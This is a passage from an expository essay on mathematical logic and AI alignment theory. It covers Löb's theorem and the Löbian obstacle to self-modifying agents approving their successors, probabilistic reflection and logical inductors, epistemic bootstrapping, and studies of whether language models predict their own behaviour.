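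However, the two kinds of evidence differ in whether they would have changed if the belief were false. If the lottery ticket were the winner, its holder would have the same evidence as she has now. If a number were composite, 20 rounds of the Miller-Rabin test would almost certainly have revealed it. Other kinds of inductive evidence differ in the same way. 3,000 random tests would almost certainly expose a fault that makes a program fail once in 100 runs, but they would probably miss one that appears once in a billion runs. The estimate that Antihydra never halts is weaker by this standard, because the calculation would have come out the same if some hidden pattern took effect only after the 275 billion steps that anyone has simulated.

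So the lottery objection applies to only some inductive evidence. It also concerns only whether a belief counts as knowledge, since a ticket holder is entirely justified in believing that she will probably lose.

### What a proof adds

The lottery does illustrate a real weakness of probabilistic evidence: small chances of error add up. Suppose someone uses 20 rounds of the Miller-Rabin test to collect a trillion random primes near 10^100. Each number that passes is guaranteed to have at most about a one in ten billion chance of being composite, which would allow about 100 composites in the whole collection. The true figure is probably far lower, and more rounds would reduce the limit. But even if she is confident about each number, she has no guarantee that all of them are prime.

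A single proof that a program outputs only primes covers all of its outputs. If there is a 1% chance that the proof contains a mistake or relies on a false assumption, the chance that any of the trillion numbers is composite is at most 1%, and this limit holds however many more the program produces. This advantage comes from proving a general statement. If each number had a separate proof with its own independent chance of a mistake, the risk of error would accumulate as it does with the tests. The risk of hardware failure also accumulates, because each run is a new physical event, as Fetzer's argument implies.

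A proof also covers inputs that an adversary chooses. If a program fails on one input in nine billion, random tests are unlikely to find the fault, but an attacker who finds it by studying the code can use it every time. When a proof covers every input, the attacker has to find a false assumption instead. Verdi's proof relied on a false assumption about its unverified code, which used line breaks to separate commands. A client could therefore hide a second command inside a request, and the server would carry out both.

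Random tests such as Freivalds' check can also be reliable against an adversary who cannot predict the coin tosses, but only because a proved theorem holds for every input.

A proof reduces what inductive evidence has to cover. Someone testing an unverified system has to consider everything the code might do. In the systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, the assumptions that failed were mostly in the specification, the tools and the connecting code, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. They built tests for just these parts, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

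## Why an agent that relies on proof cannot certify its own reasoning

A general proof is especially attractive for an agent that rewrites its own code many times, because the risk of error does not accumulate with each rewrite. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post, gives this reason for studying agents that rely on something like proof, though it describes such agents as very far from a realistic AI. The post announced a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves.

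To approve all its future versions at once, an agent would have to prove that its own way of reasoning is reliable. Two theorems of logic limit how much of this it can prove.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite text, so a number can encode it, and claims about proofs become claims about numbers. One such claim is that no number encodes a proof in T of 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, in his second incompleteness theorem, that if T is consistent, T cannot prove this claim.

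Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. Here □A means "T has a proof of A", and A → B means "if A, then B". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. So unless T can prove A, it cannot prove that its proofs of A would be reliable.

The derivation uses three facts about T:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can reproduce.
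2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A together make a proof of B.
3. T proves □A → □□A, because T can carry out the reasoning behind fact 1.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a program can contain a copy of its own text. L means "if T has a proof of this sentence, then A", and T proves that L is equivalent to □L → A. If T proves □A → A, it also proves every line of this table:

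| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → A) | Meaning of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → A) | Step 1, facts 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Step 2, fact 2 |
| 4 | □L → □□L | Fact 3 |
| 5 | □L → □A | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → A | Step 5 and □A → A |
| 7 | L | Step 6 and the meaning of L |
| 8 | □L | Step 7, fact 1 |
| 9 | A | Steps 6 and 8 |

Gödel's theorem follows if A is the sentence 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, □A → A then means that T has no proof of 0 = 1, so T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove 0 = 1.

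Real agents have limited time and memory, so they can search only for proofs up to some length. This limit doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources. The paper also uses the theorem to show that two identical programs can cooperate in a game where each would gain by cheating the other. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Their code therefore makes it provable that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate.

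### The Löbian obstacle

Consider an agent that acts only when T proves that the act is safe. It could build a successor that uses the same rule and the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The successor's code shows that it will do an act b only if T proves that b is safe, so the agent can prove

successor does b → □(b is safe).

To conclude that b is safe, the agent also needs

□(b is safe) → b is safe.

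By Löb's theorem, the agent's proof system T can prove "if T proves this act safe, then it is safe" only for acts that T already proves safe. If T proved this statement for every act, it would prove every act safe, and the agent's rule of acting only on proofs would no longer exclude anything. This is called the Löbian obstacle. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor with the same proof system on the ground that the successor's proofs are sound.

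An agent has the same difficulty justifying its own reasoning. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* describes an agent choosing between two boxes. Its proof engine can work out that box B would kill it and box A contains a nickel. Before using the engine, the agent might wonder whether it could save energy by guessing. A good reason to use the engine would be that if the engine concludes that box A is better, then box A is better. But if the engine could prove this if-then statement, it would also prove that box A is better, whatever the boxes contained.

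*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes an agent that builds an assistant to look for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent knows that the assistant uses the formal system T correctly, so it knows that A is provable in T (□A), but its rule requires A itself. It therefore has to check the whole proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. Sometimes this is impossible, because a proof of A can be too long to write out even when there is a short proof that it exists.

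Weaver shows that letting the agent act on □A whenever it could act on A doesn't solve the problem. The agent might need to establish a statement about all whole numbers before it acts, and T might prove that each instance has a proof in T without proving the general statement. An example is the statement that the number g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If g doesn't encode one, T can prove this by calculation. If g does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that the statement has a proof in T for every g. But the general statement is that T is consistent, which T cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

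The agent also cannot read "provable" as "true" wherever it occurs. Peano arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable in it, then 0 = 1 is provable in it. Replacing "provable" with "true" gives "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Why the agent cannot check each act in advance

The agent would not need to trust the successor's reasoning in general if it could work out everything the successor would do and prove each act safe, but that would defeat the purpose of building a better reasoner. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger program could play those moves herself and be just as strong.

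Yudkowsky and Herreshoff adopt the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The agent then has to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses its actions, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the most obvious one, that the successor's proofs are sound.

The agent could instead check each proof before the successor acts on it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Weaver suggests a similar arrangement, in which the successor serves only as an assistant that can think but not act. An agent that modifies itself might then have to leave some parts of its code unchanged. The drawback is that the original checker must approve every action, and no later version of the agent can replace that checker with a better one.

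### Successors with weaker axioms

T cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable, but a stronger theory can. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ has the axioms of T₀, plus "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every sentence A. T₂ adds "if T₁ proves A, then A" to T₁, and so on. If the axioms of T₀ are true, all these additions are true.

In the simplest partial solution that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, an agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on. After five replacements, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another like itself. Starting with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ only delays this. Each successor also has weaker axioms than its builder, so it is worse in that respect even if it finds proofs faster.

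Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions in which the sequence of agents never ends. Each agent can justify building the next, and none falls below a fixed minimum of deductive power. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes fundamentally.

Weaver's solution adds the notion of an assertible sentence, meaning one that has a perfect rational justification. His system assumes that if A holds, A is assertible, but does not assume the reverse. It can then prove that all its theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the system does not prove in general that its theorems are true. A separate rule lets an agent act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A, which solves the problem of the assistant's report.

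The system has two drawbacks. It must give up the law that either a sentence or its negation holds, at least for sentences about assertibility, because that law would lead to a contradiction. And even if its original axioms are consistent, the system may prove that 0 = 1 is assertible if those axioms are false.

Weaver's scheme handles successors that act on their own by giving each agent a different standard for acting. The first agent acts if it can prove that doing so makes it assertible that the goal will be achieved, with "it is assertible that" repeated k₁ times. The next agent uses k₂ in place of k₁, and the axioms include k₁ = k₂ + 1, k₂ = k₃ + 1, and so on without end. The extra level of assertibility at each step lets an agent accept the next one's standard.

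No contradiction follows from these equations, because a proof can use only finitely many of them, and ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy them all, since a whole number cannot decrease by one forever without becoming negative. The agents therefore rely on axioms that are not true of ordinary numbers.

Endless trust can also lead an agent to act badly. Suppose an agent has to make sure a button gets pressed, but any day will do. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's version of itself, and each version can prove that whatever the next one proves is true. Today's version knows that tomorrow's will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

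Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. The limit on replacements is a drawback, but it prevents the paradox in the sequence from T₅ to T₀, because the agent that uses T₀ has no successor it can trust and must press the button itself. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the general difficulty that the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can let an agent procrastinate forever.

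Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented one way for a logic to reason about its own proofs. They used HOL4, a proof checker whose logic is richer than Peano arithmetic. Proving that logic sound from within still required an extra assumption, which they reduced to a standard one about the existence of very large infinite sets.

### Trusting the logic from outside

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects to defining "trust" as a formal proof that another agent's conclusions will be true. Any agent that acts on proofs in a formal theory T already relies on T being sound, although T cannot prove its own soundness. The agent could believe that T is sound without making this an axiom of T. The same belief would cover proofs in T by any other agent, including a successor.

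In the discussion that followed, a critic asked what the agent would do differently because of this belief. If the agent infers A from □A, it is in effect using a larger system, T plus the claim that T is sound. With this system, it can approve agents that act on proofs in T, but not agents that also act on the belief that T is sound. Because it now acts on that belief itself, it still cannot approve a copy of itself. Adding an axiom that the whole larger system is sound, including that axiom, would remove the restriction, but by Löb's theorem the system would then prove everything.

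The post's author answered that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces only valid proofs in T. That is enough for an assistant that supplies proofs, but a successor that has to approve its own successors will need the same belief about T to do so.

A designer could also write into the agent's rule that any successor with the same rule is acceptable. The agent would then copy itself without a reason to think the copies are safe, and it would have no basis for adopting better axioms.

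The objection is still right that belief in a logic's soundness can be justified without a proof in that logic. For example, mathematicians have used Peano arithmetic for more than a century without finding a contradiction. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but it doesn't weaken this evidence.

### Changing the rules of belief

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) applies Löb's theorem to belief by reading □A as "the agent believes A". Fact 3 then becomes positive introspection, the principle that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. The usual logic of belief includes both this principle and the rule that an agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that the two conflict if the agent can reason about sentences that refer to themselves.

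The logic rules out believing a contradiction, so it is a theorem that the agent does not believe 0 = 1. The statement "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is therefore also a theorem, because its first part is never true. The agent believes all theorems, including this one. By Löb's theorem for belief, it then believes 0 = 1, which the logic rules out.

Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics give up positive introspection. They also drop the principle that if an agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not believe it, because this principle would restore positive introspection. One logic adds a weaker condition called Reasonable Belief, under which an agent that believes A does not believe that it fails to know A. The other requires only that such an agent does not know that it fails to know A.

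This is little help to an agent that acts on formal proofs, because fact 3 then follows from how proof checking works. The agent cannot give up that fact as it might give up a principle about belief.

The Löb-safe logics also face an older paradox, a version of which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know D, which is what D means, so D is a theorem. Both logics assume that the agent knows every theorem, so the agent also knows D, which is a contradiction. This argument does not use positive introspection. To avoid the paradox, the logics would have to exclude sentences like D, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like reasoners should allow self-reference.

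Christiano and colleagues think a heuristic estimator could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to estimates that later arguments can overturn. Their example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that, for any finite set of its axioms, it has a proof that those axioms are consistent. Any contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, yet ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. An estimator could treat the result about finite sets as a reason to expect ZFC to be consistent, then change its estimate if someone found a contradiction.

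## What an agent can learn about its own reasoning by induction

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving that its own proofs are reliable in general. A reasoner that works with probabilities can still expect most of its conclusions to be right, and can lower that expectation if they turn out wrong. To do this, it must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which leads to paradoxes.

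### What probability recovers

In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it was not. The usual remedies are to define truth in a richer language or to let some sentences be neither true nor false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found the second remedy unsatisfying because it leaves many ordinary statements undefined as well as the paradoxes. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, they proposed that a language could contain a symbol for its own probabilities, even though it cannot contain one for its own truth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes part of the paper in its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

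Let P(φ) be the probability a reasoner gives to φ. Ideally, the reasoner would be certain of a statement about its own probabilities exactly when the statement is true:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this rule for every sentence. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the reasoner is certain of this and therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is below 1, so by the rule P(G) is below 1, which is also a contradiction.

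Christiano and his co-authors kept only half of the rule and called it the reflection principle: if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* considers the case where G is equivalent to "P(G) < p". If P(G) were above p, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below p, the reasoner would be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must equal p.

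In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A reasoner that obeys the reflection principle gives it a probability of exactly 30%. The reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is not.

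The weaker principle permits an error smaller than any positive number. When p is 1, P(G) is 1, so the reasoner is certain that P(G) is below 1, which is false. But for each number less than 1, it is also certain that P(G) is above that number.

To show that such a P exists, Christiano and his co-authors matched each candidate P with the set of coherent probability assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one candidate belongs to its own set. The proof gives no method for calculating this P, and because P is coherent, no computer could calculate it for all of arithmetic.

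A second limit, which resembles Löb's theorem, is that a reasoner can obey the reflection principle but cannot be certain that it always does. A later post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, extends this result. It shows that a reasoner that obeys the principle can only assign probability zero to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey a version of the principle stated in its own language. This ruled out a plan to start with a small probability for the claim and raise it by conditioning on the claim.

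Even the rule "if I am certain of something, I am certain that I am certain of it" leads to a contradiction when taken as an axiom. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a sentence λ that means "I am not certain of λ". If the reasoner were certain of λ, it would be certain that it was not certain of λ. By the rule, it would also be certain that it was certain of λ. It cannot be certain of both, so it is not certain of λ, which is what λ means. This argument proves λ, and the reasoner is certain of whatever it can prove, so it is also certain of λ.

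### What a logical inductor learns about itself

Logical inductors are computable, and they avoid these contradictions by being only approximately right about themselves. The criterion that defines them treats the probability of a sentence φ as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. A slow theorem prover, called the deductive process, gradually settles which shares pay. A computable sequence of daily prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

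Garrabrant and colleagues proved several theorems about an inductor's knowledge of itself. These concern lists of sentences, one for each day, that a fast program can write out. For example, the sentence for day n might be "on day n, my probability for φ is between 0.6 and 0.7". As n grows, the probability that the inductor gives this sentence on day n approaches 1 on days when the sentence is true and 0 on days when it is false. The exceptions are days when the probability for φ is within a small margin of 0.6 or 0.7, and this margin can shrink towards zero over time.

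An inductor also learns to trust its axioms for proofs of any length it can specify. Let f be a computable function, such as f(n) = 10^(10^n). If the axioms are consistent, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to there being no proof of a contradiction from them in f(n) symbols or fewer tends to 1. Each of these statements is a theorem, because a finite search would confirm it, but the search soon becomes far too long to carry out. If the inductor kept pricing shares in these statements well below $1, a trader could keep buying them and collect when the theorem prover eventually proved the statements.

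Assuming that every theory is consistent until a contradiction turns up would give the same result, but anyone who did this would trust an inconsistent theory until the contradiction was found, which could take a very long time. If a fast program can list a series of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to give each one a probability near 1 of being inconsistent by the day it comes up, possibly long before the theorem prover finds the contradiction.

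### A sentence about its own probability

For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, the logical inductor's probability for χₙ is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the inductor's probability for χₙ on day n converges to 0.8.

If the price of χₙ was below 79 cents on infinitely many of these days, the sentence would be true on each of them, and a trader who bought a share each time would gain at least 21 cents per share. If the price was above 81 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader could sell shares for more than 81 cents each and never have to pay anything out. Either strategy would bring unlimited profits, so the price can leave the range from 79 to 81 cents only finitely often. The same argument applies to any narrower range around 80 cents.

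Whether χₙ is true depends on which side of 0.8 its price falls on day n. The gap between the price and 0.8 becomes too small for an efficient trader to exploit, and the proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to around 80%. But someone with enough computing power could calculate the price for day n precisely and know whether χₙ was true.

This result depends on a restriction on the traders. Without it, a trader could buy one share if the price is below 80 cents and sell one otherwise. If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and the trader gains more than 20 cents. If the price is 80 cents or more, the sentence is false and the trader keeps at least 80 cents. The trader profits at every price, so logical inductors could not exist if the criterion allowed this strategy. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price.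 A trader who buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

### Trusting later conclusions

An agent that trusts its own reasoning should expect its later conclusions to be accurate. One condition is that it should not be able to predict which way its probabilities will move. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors come to satisfy this condition, which they call no expected net update:

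P_now(φ) ≈ E_now[P_later(φ)],

where E_now is the average the inductor expects today. Heuristic estimators should meet a similar condition.

Expecting your future probabilities to average out to your current one is too weak to count as trust in your future reasoning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an example. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 1/2 today and expects to work out tomorrow whether φ is true. It also expects to then give φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected probability for tomorrow is 1/2, the same as today's, even though it expects to be completely wrong.

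A better definition of trust considers what the reasoner would conclude if it learned its own later opinion:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If an agent learns that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, it should now be at least 95% confident of φ, even if φ seemed unlikely before. This is the probabilistic counterpart of "if I prove A, then A is true".

But a reasoner should not satisfy this condition for every sentence. Let χ be the sentence "P_later(χ) < p". If the reasoner has exact information that P_later(χ) will be above p, it can infer that χ is false. Its probability for χ should then be 0, not p or more, which is more accurate than its later probability.

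Logical inductors satisfy a version that uses only limited precision. Let w be a weight that is 0 if P_later(φ) is p or less, rises steadily as P_later(φ) increases from p to p + δ, and is 1 from there on. Let [φ] be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is that, in the long run and up to a vanishing error,

E_now([φ] × w) ≥ p × E_now(w).

To see how this handles the paradox, let χ be the sentence "P_later(χ) < 0.5", and suppose the inductor's later probability for χ will be within a millionth of 0.5. If δ is 0.001 and p is 0.49, then w is 1 whether that later probability falls above or below 0.5. The condition then requires today's probability for χ to be at least 0.49, and it is met because today's probability is about 0.5.

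If p is exactly 0.5, w is above 0 only when P_later(χ) is above 0.5, and in that case χ is false, so the left side is 0. The right side is at most 0.0005, because w is at most one millionth divided by 0.001, or 1/1,000. This difference disappears as the inductor's later probabilities approach 0.5.

### Doubt about consistency

The inductor expects no contradiction within any computable bound, but it never becomes certain that its axioms are consistent. Logical inductors are non-dogmatic, meaning that their probabilities converge to 1 only for sentences the axioms prove and to 0 only for sentences the axioms refute. By Gödel's second theorem, the axioms do not prove their own consistency, so the inductor's probability for it must converge to a value below 1.

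Non-dogmatism follows from another trading argument. If the price of "my axioms are inconsistent" fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, the next for 25 cents, the next for 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but the possible winnings would grow without limit, because the theorem prover could never rule out a payout.

This is true even though the inductor's probability for each bounded statement tends to 1. The reason is that the axioms of arithmetic also describe structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, an extra number counts as encoding a proof of 0 = 1. The theorem prover never proves anything that rules these structures out. Garrabrant and colleagues do not show that the limiting probability of consistency is particularly high.

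### Programs that do the opposite of a forecast

In a 1963 essay on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, Hilary Putnam argued that no computable forecasting method can learn every computable pattern. The simplest form of the argument starts with any program F that forecasts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Before producing each bit, a second program uses its own copy of F to calculate F's probability that the bit will be a 1. It outputs 0 if this probability is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

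The second program, called a diagonal program, follows a fixed rule, yet F never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Someone who knew both programs could predict every bit by doing the diagonal program's calculation. But if that person's method were computable, it would fail in the same way on another diagonal program.

Putnam also wanted an inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine could calculate. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how these aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic. In Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, every true statement of arithmetic has probability 1. An arithmetical formula for these probabilities would therefore define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The paper also examines a weaker framework based on what is provable.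 This framework allows probabilities that an arithmetical formula can define, but none that a program can compute.

Logical inductors avoid this conflict because a program computes only each day's prices, and the coherent probabilities those prices approach are uncomputable. They can't avoid diagonal programs, though. If a program on day n outputs 1 exactly when the inductor's probability for that output is below 1/2, it behaves like the self-referring sentence with p = 0.5. The inductor's forecast converges to 1/2, which is the best available because any other forecast would be further from the output it led to.

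*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, describes imaginary devices that handle such programs differently. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above p, even if the given program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

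Suppose a program queries an oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If that probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes", so q would be 1 and the program would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no", so q would be 0 and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, which means the oracle answers "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability.

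The oracle has to be right about the probability before the coin lands, so the program cannot exploit its answer. The coin also makes the program's output random, so no calculation could reveal it in advance. By contrast, a logical inductor's prices are not random, so an observer with more computing time can find out what the diagonal program does. No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approximate one with answers that settle in the limit.

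If an agent always does the opposite of what it predicts it will do, it is its own diagonal program, and its predictions cannot be accurate however well it understands its own code.

### Guarantees without a date

The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing an inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every probability to 0 on day 23, and the inductor would still meet the logical induction criterion. So an agent that knows only that it meets the criterion cannot tell whether its beliefs today are good.

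It also cannot, in general, calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could find, for every sentence, a day after which the inductor's probability stays within 1/4 of its limit. We could then put each sentence in a "high" group if its probability on that day was above 1/2, and in a "low" group otherwise. Every sentence the axioms prove would be in the high group, and every sentence they refute in the low group.

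But another program, Z, could look up the group of the sentence "Z outputs 0", then output 1 if the sentence was in the high group and 0 if it was in the low group. In the first case the axioms refute a sentence in the high group, and in the second they prove one in the low group. So no program can calculate these waiting times for every sentence. An observer waiting for a program to halt can't always calculate how long to wait either.

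An agent running a specific inductor could learn more than this by studying the algorithm. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has poor bounds on how fast it converges, and they consider it impractical. The agent would have to judge from experience whether its beliefs had become reliable.

### Checking a faculty with itself

Judging from experience is harder when the agent can check its record only with its own faculties. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

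Vogel presented this as a problem for reliabilism, the view that a belief is knowledge if it is true and comes from a reliable process. If the gauge is reliable, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and her observations of the gauge all seem to count as knowledge. She can then conclude by ordinary induction that the gauge is reliable. Yet she has plainly not found out that the gauge works. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

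Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that the problem arises not only for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable. On such a theory, someone could look at a series of cards, note each card's colour and how it appeared to her, and conclude that her colour vision is excellent.

James Van Cleve defended some circular support of this kind. In *Reliability, Justification, and the Problem of Induction* (1984), he considered the argument that induction will usually work in the future because it has usually worked in the past. The conclusion is not among the premises, but the argument uses induction, the rule it supports. Van Cleve held that the argument can justify its conclusion if induction is in fact reliable, because a person need not know that a rule is reliable before using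 it.

He later argued, in *Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?* (2003), that the alternative is scepticism. If people had to know that a source was reliable before they could learn anything from it, they would need a second source to establish this, then a third to establish that the second was reliable, and so on, so they could never begin to learn.

A common objection to circular support is that a bad rule can also support itself. Someone who always expects the opposite of past experience will find that this policy has usually failed, and will therefore expect it to succeed next time. Van Cleve can reply that this rule is unreliable, so it justifies nothing. This reply is consistent, but it does not help someone find out whether her own rule is reliable.

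Roxanne's belief about the tank always agrees with the gauge because she gets it from the gauge. She would have the same perfect record if the gauge were stuck on "full", so under probability theory the record should not change her confidence in the gauge at all. Van Cleve may be right that she can start by trusting the gauge, but she needs a check that could have failed.

An agent can sometimes use one of its own abilities as such a check. If a flawed Pentium chip repeated one of its faulty divisions, it would get the same wrong answer. But if it multiplied the result by the divisor, it would not get back the number it had divided. Multiplication uses a different part of the chip, so it can expose a fault in the division.

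A logical inductor's record is also better than Roxanne's, because the theorem prover settles many of the sentences the inductor has forecast without using the forecasts. But the agent has to trust the theorem prover, and the settled sentences are a biased sample, since most have short proofs. A good record on these gives weaker support to the agent's beliefs about sentences that will take much longer to settle, which is where it needs induction most.

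### Do language models predict themselves better than outsiders can?

An agent might have evidence about itself that an outside observer lacks. Researchers have tested this with language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. If a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model that has seen the same examples of that behaviour, it may have some access to itself that the other does not.

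Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained each model to predict its own behaviour, and trained a different model to predict that behaviour from the same records. Llama 3 70B was right about itself in just under half of the cases, while GPT-4o, a stronger model in general, was right about Llama in just under a third.

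They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training. Without new training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the earlier records. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks. The researchers did not find it when the model had to predict features of longer responses, such as stories, or when the task was unlike those in its training.

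Two models compared in this way may differ in more than their access to themselves. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models that were as similar as possible. They measured the probabilities that 21 open models assigned to various sentences and words, then asked the models directly which sentences were grammatical or which word was likely to come next. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The models had not been trained to report on themselves, so this does not contradict the earlier result.

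Training seems to affect how well models can explain themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what their internal features represent and how particular parts of the input affect their output. A model usually learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

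An agent deciding whether to rely on its own conclusions most needs to predict whether its answers will be correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting a task. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from those they would fail, but all were overconfident.

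*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that a model predicting whether its own answers were correct generally did no better than an unrelated model judging the same answers. Records of past successes and failures, which an outside observer could have kept just as well, improved the predictions. A predictor trained on the records of several models could also judge the answers of other models. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the size of any advantage may have changed.

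## Whether induction is enough for building a successor

An agent that cannot prove its successor is safe may still have good inductive evidence that it is. In the 2013 exchange, Jacob Steinhardt and Benja Fallenstein disagreed about whether such evidence could ever be strong enough. Steinhardt was a graduate student who had worked on program verification, and Fallenstein worked on the Löbian obstacle.

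### The 2013 dispute

Steinhardt doubted that Löb's theorem mattered much in practice. People predict their own behaviour without proving anything about it, and he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. Another commenter objected that these predictions often fail, for example when people forget how differently they act in another mood.

Steinhardt also pointed out that engineers routinely prove facts about programs, because they can choose programs that are easy to reason about. A self-modifying agent could do the same. It could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list which groups might follow which under a new decision procedure, and check every path through the list. Including transitions that never happen may make the agent reject a safe procedure, but won't make it approve an unsafe one. Alternatively, the agent could require every proposed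 modification to come with a proof of safety.

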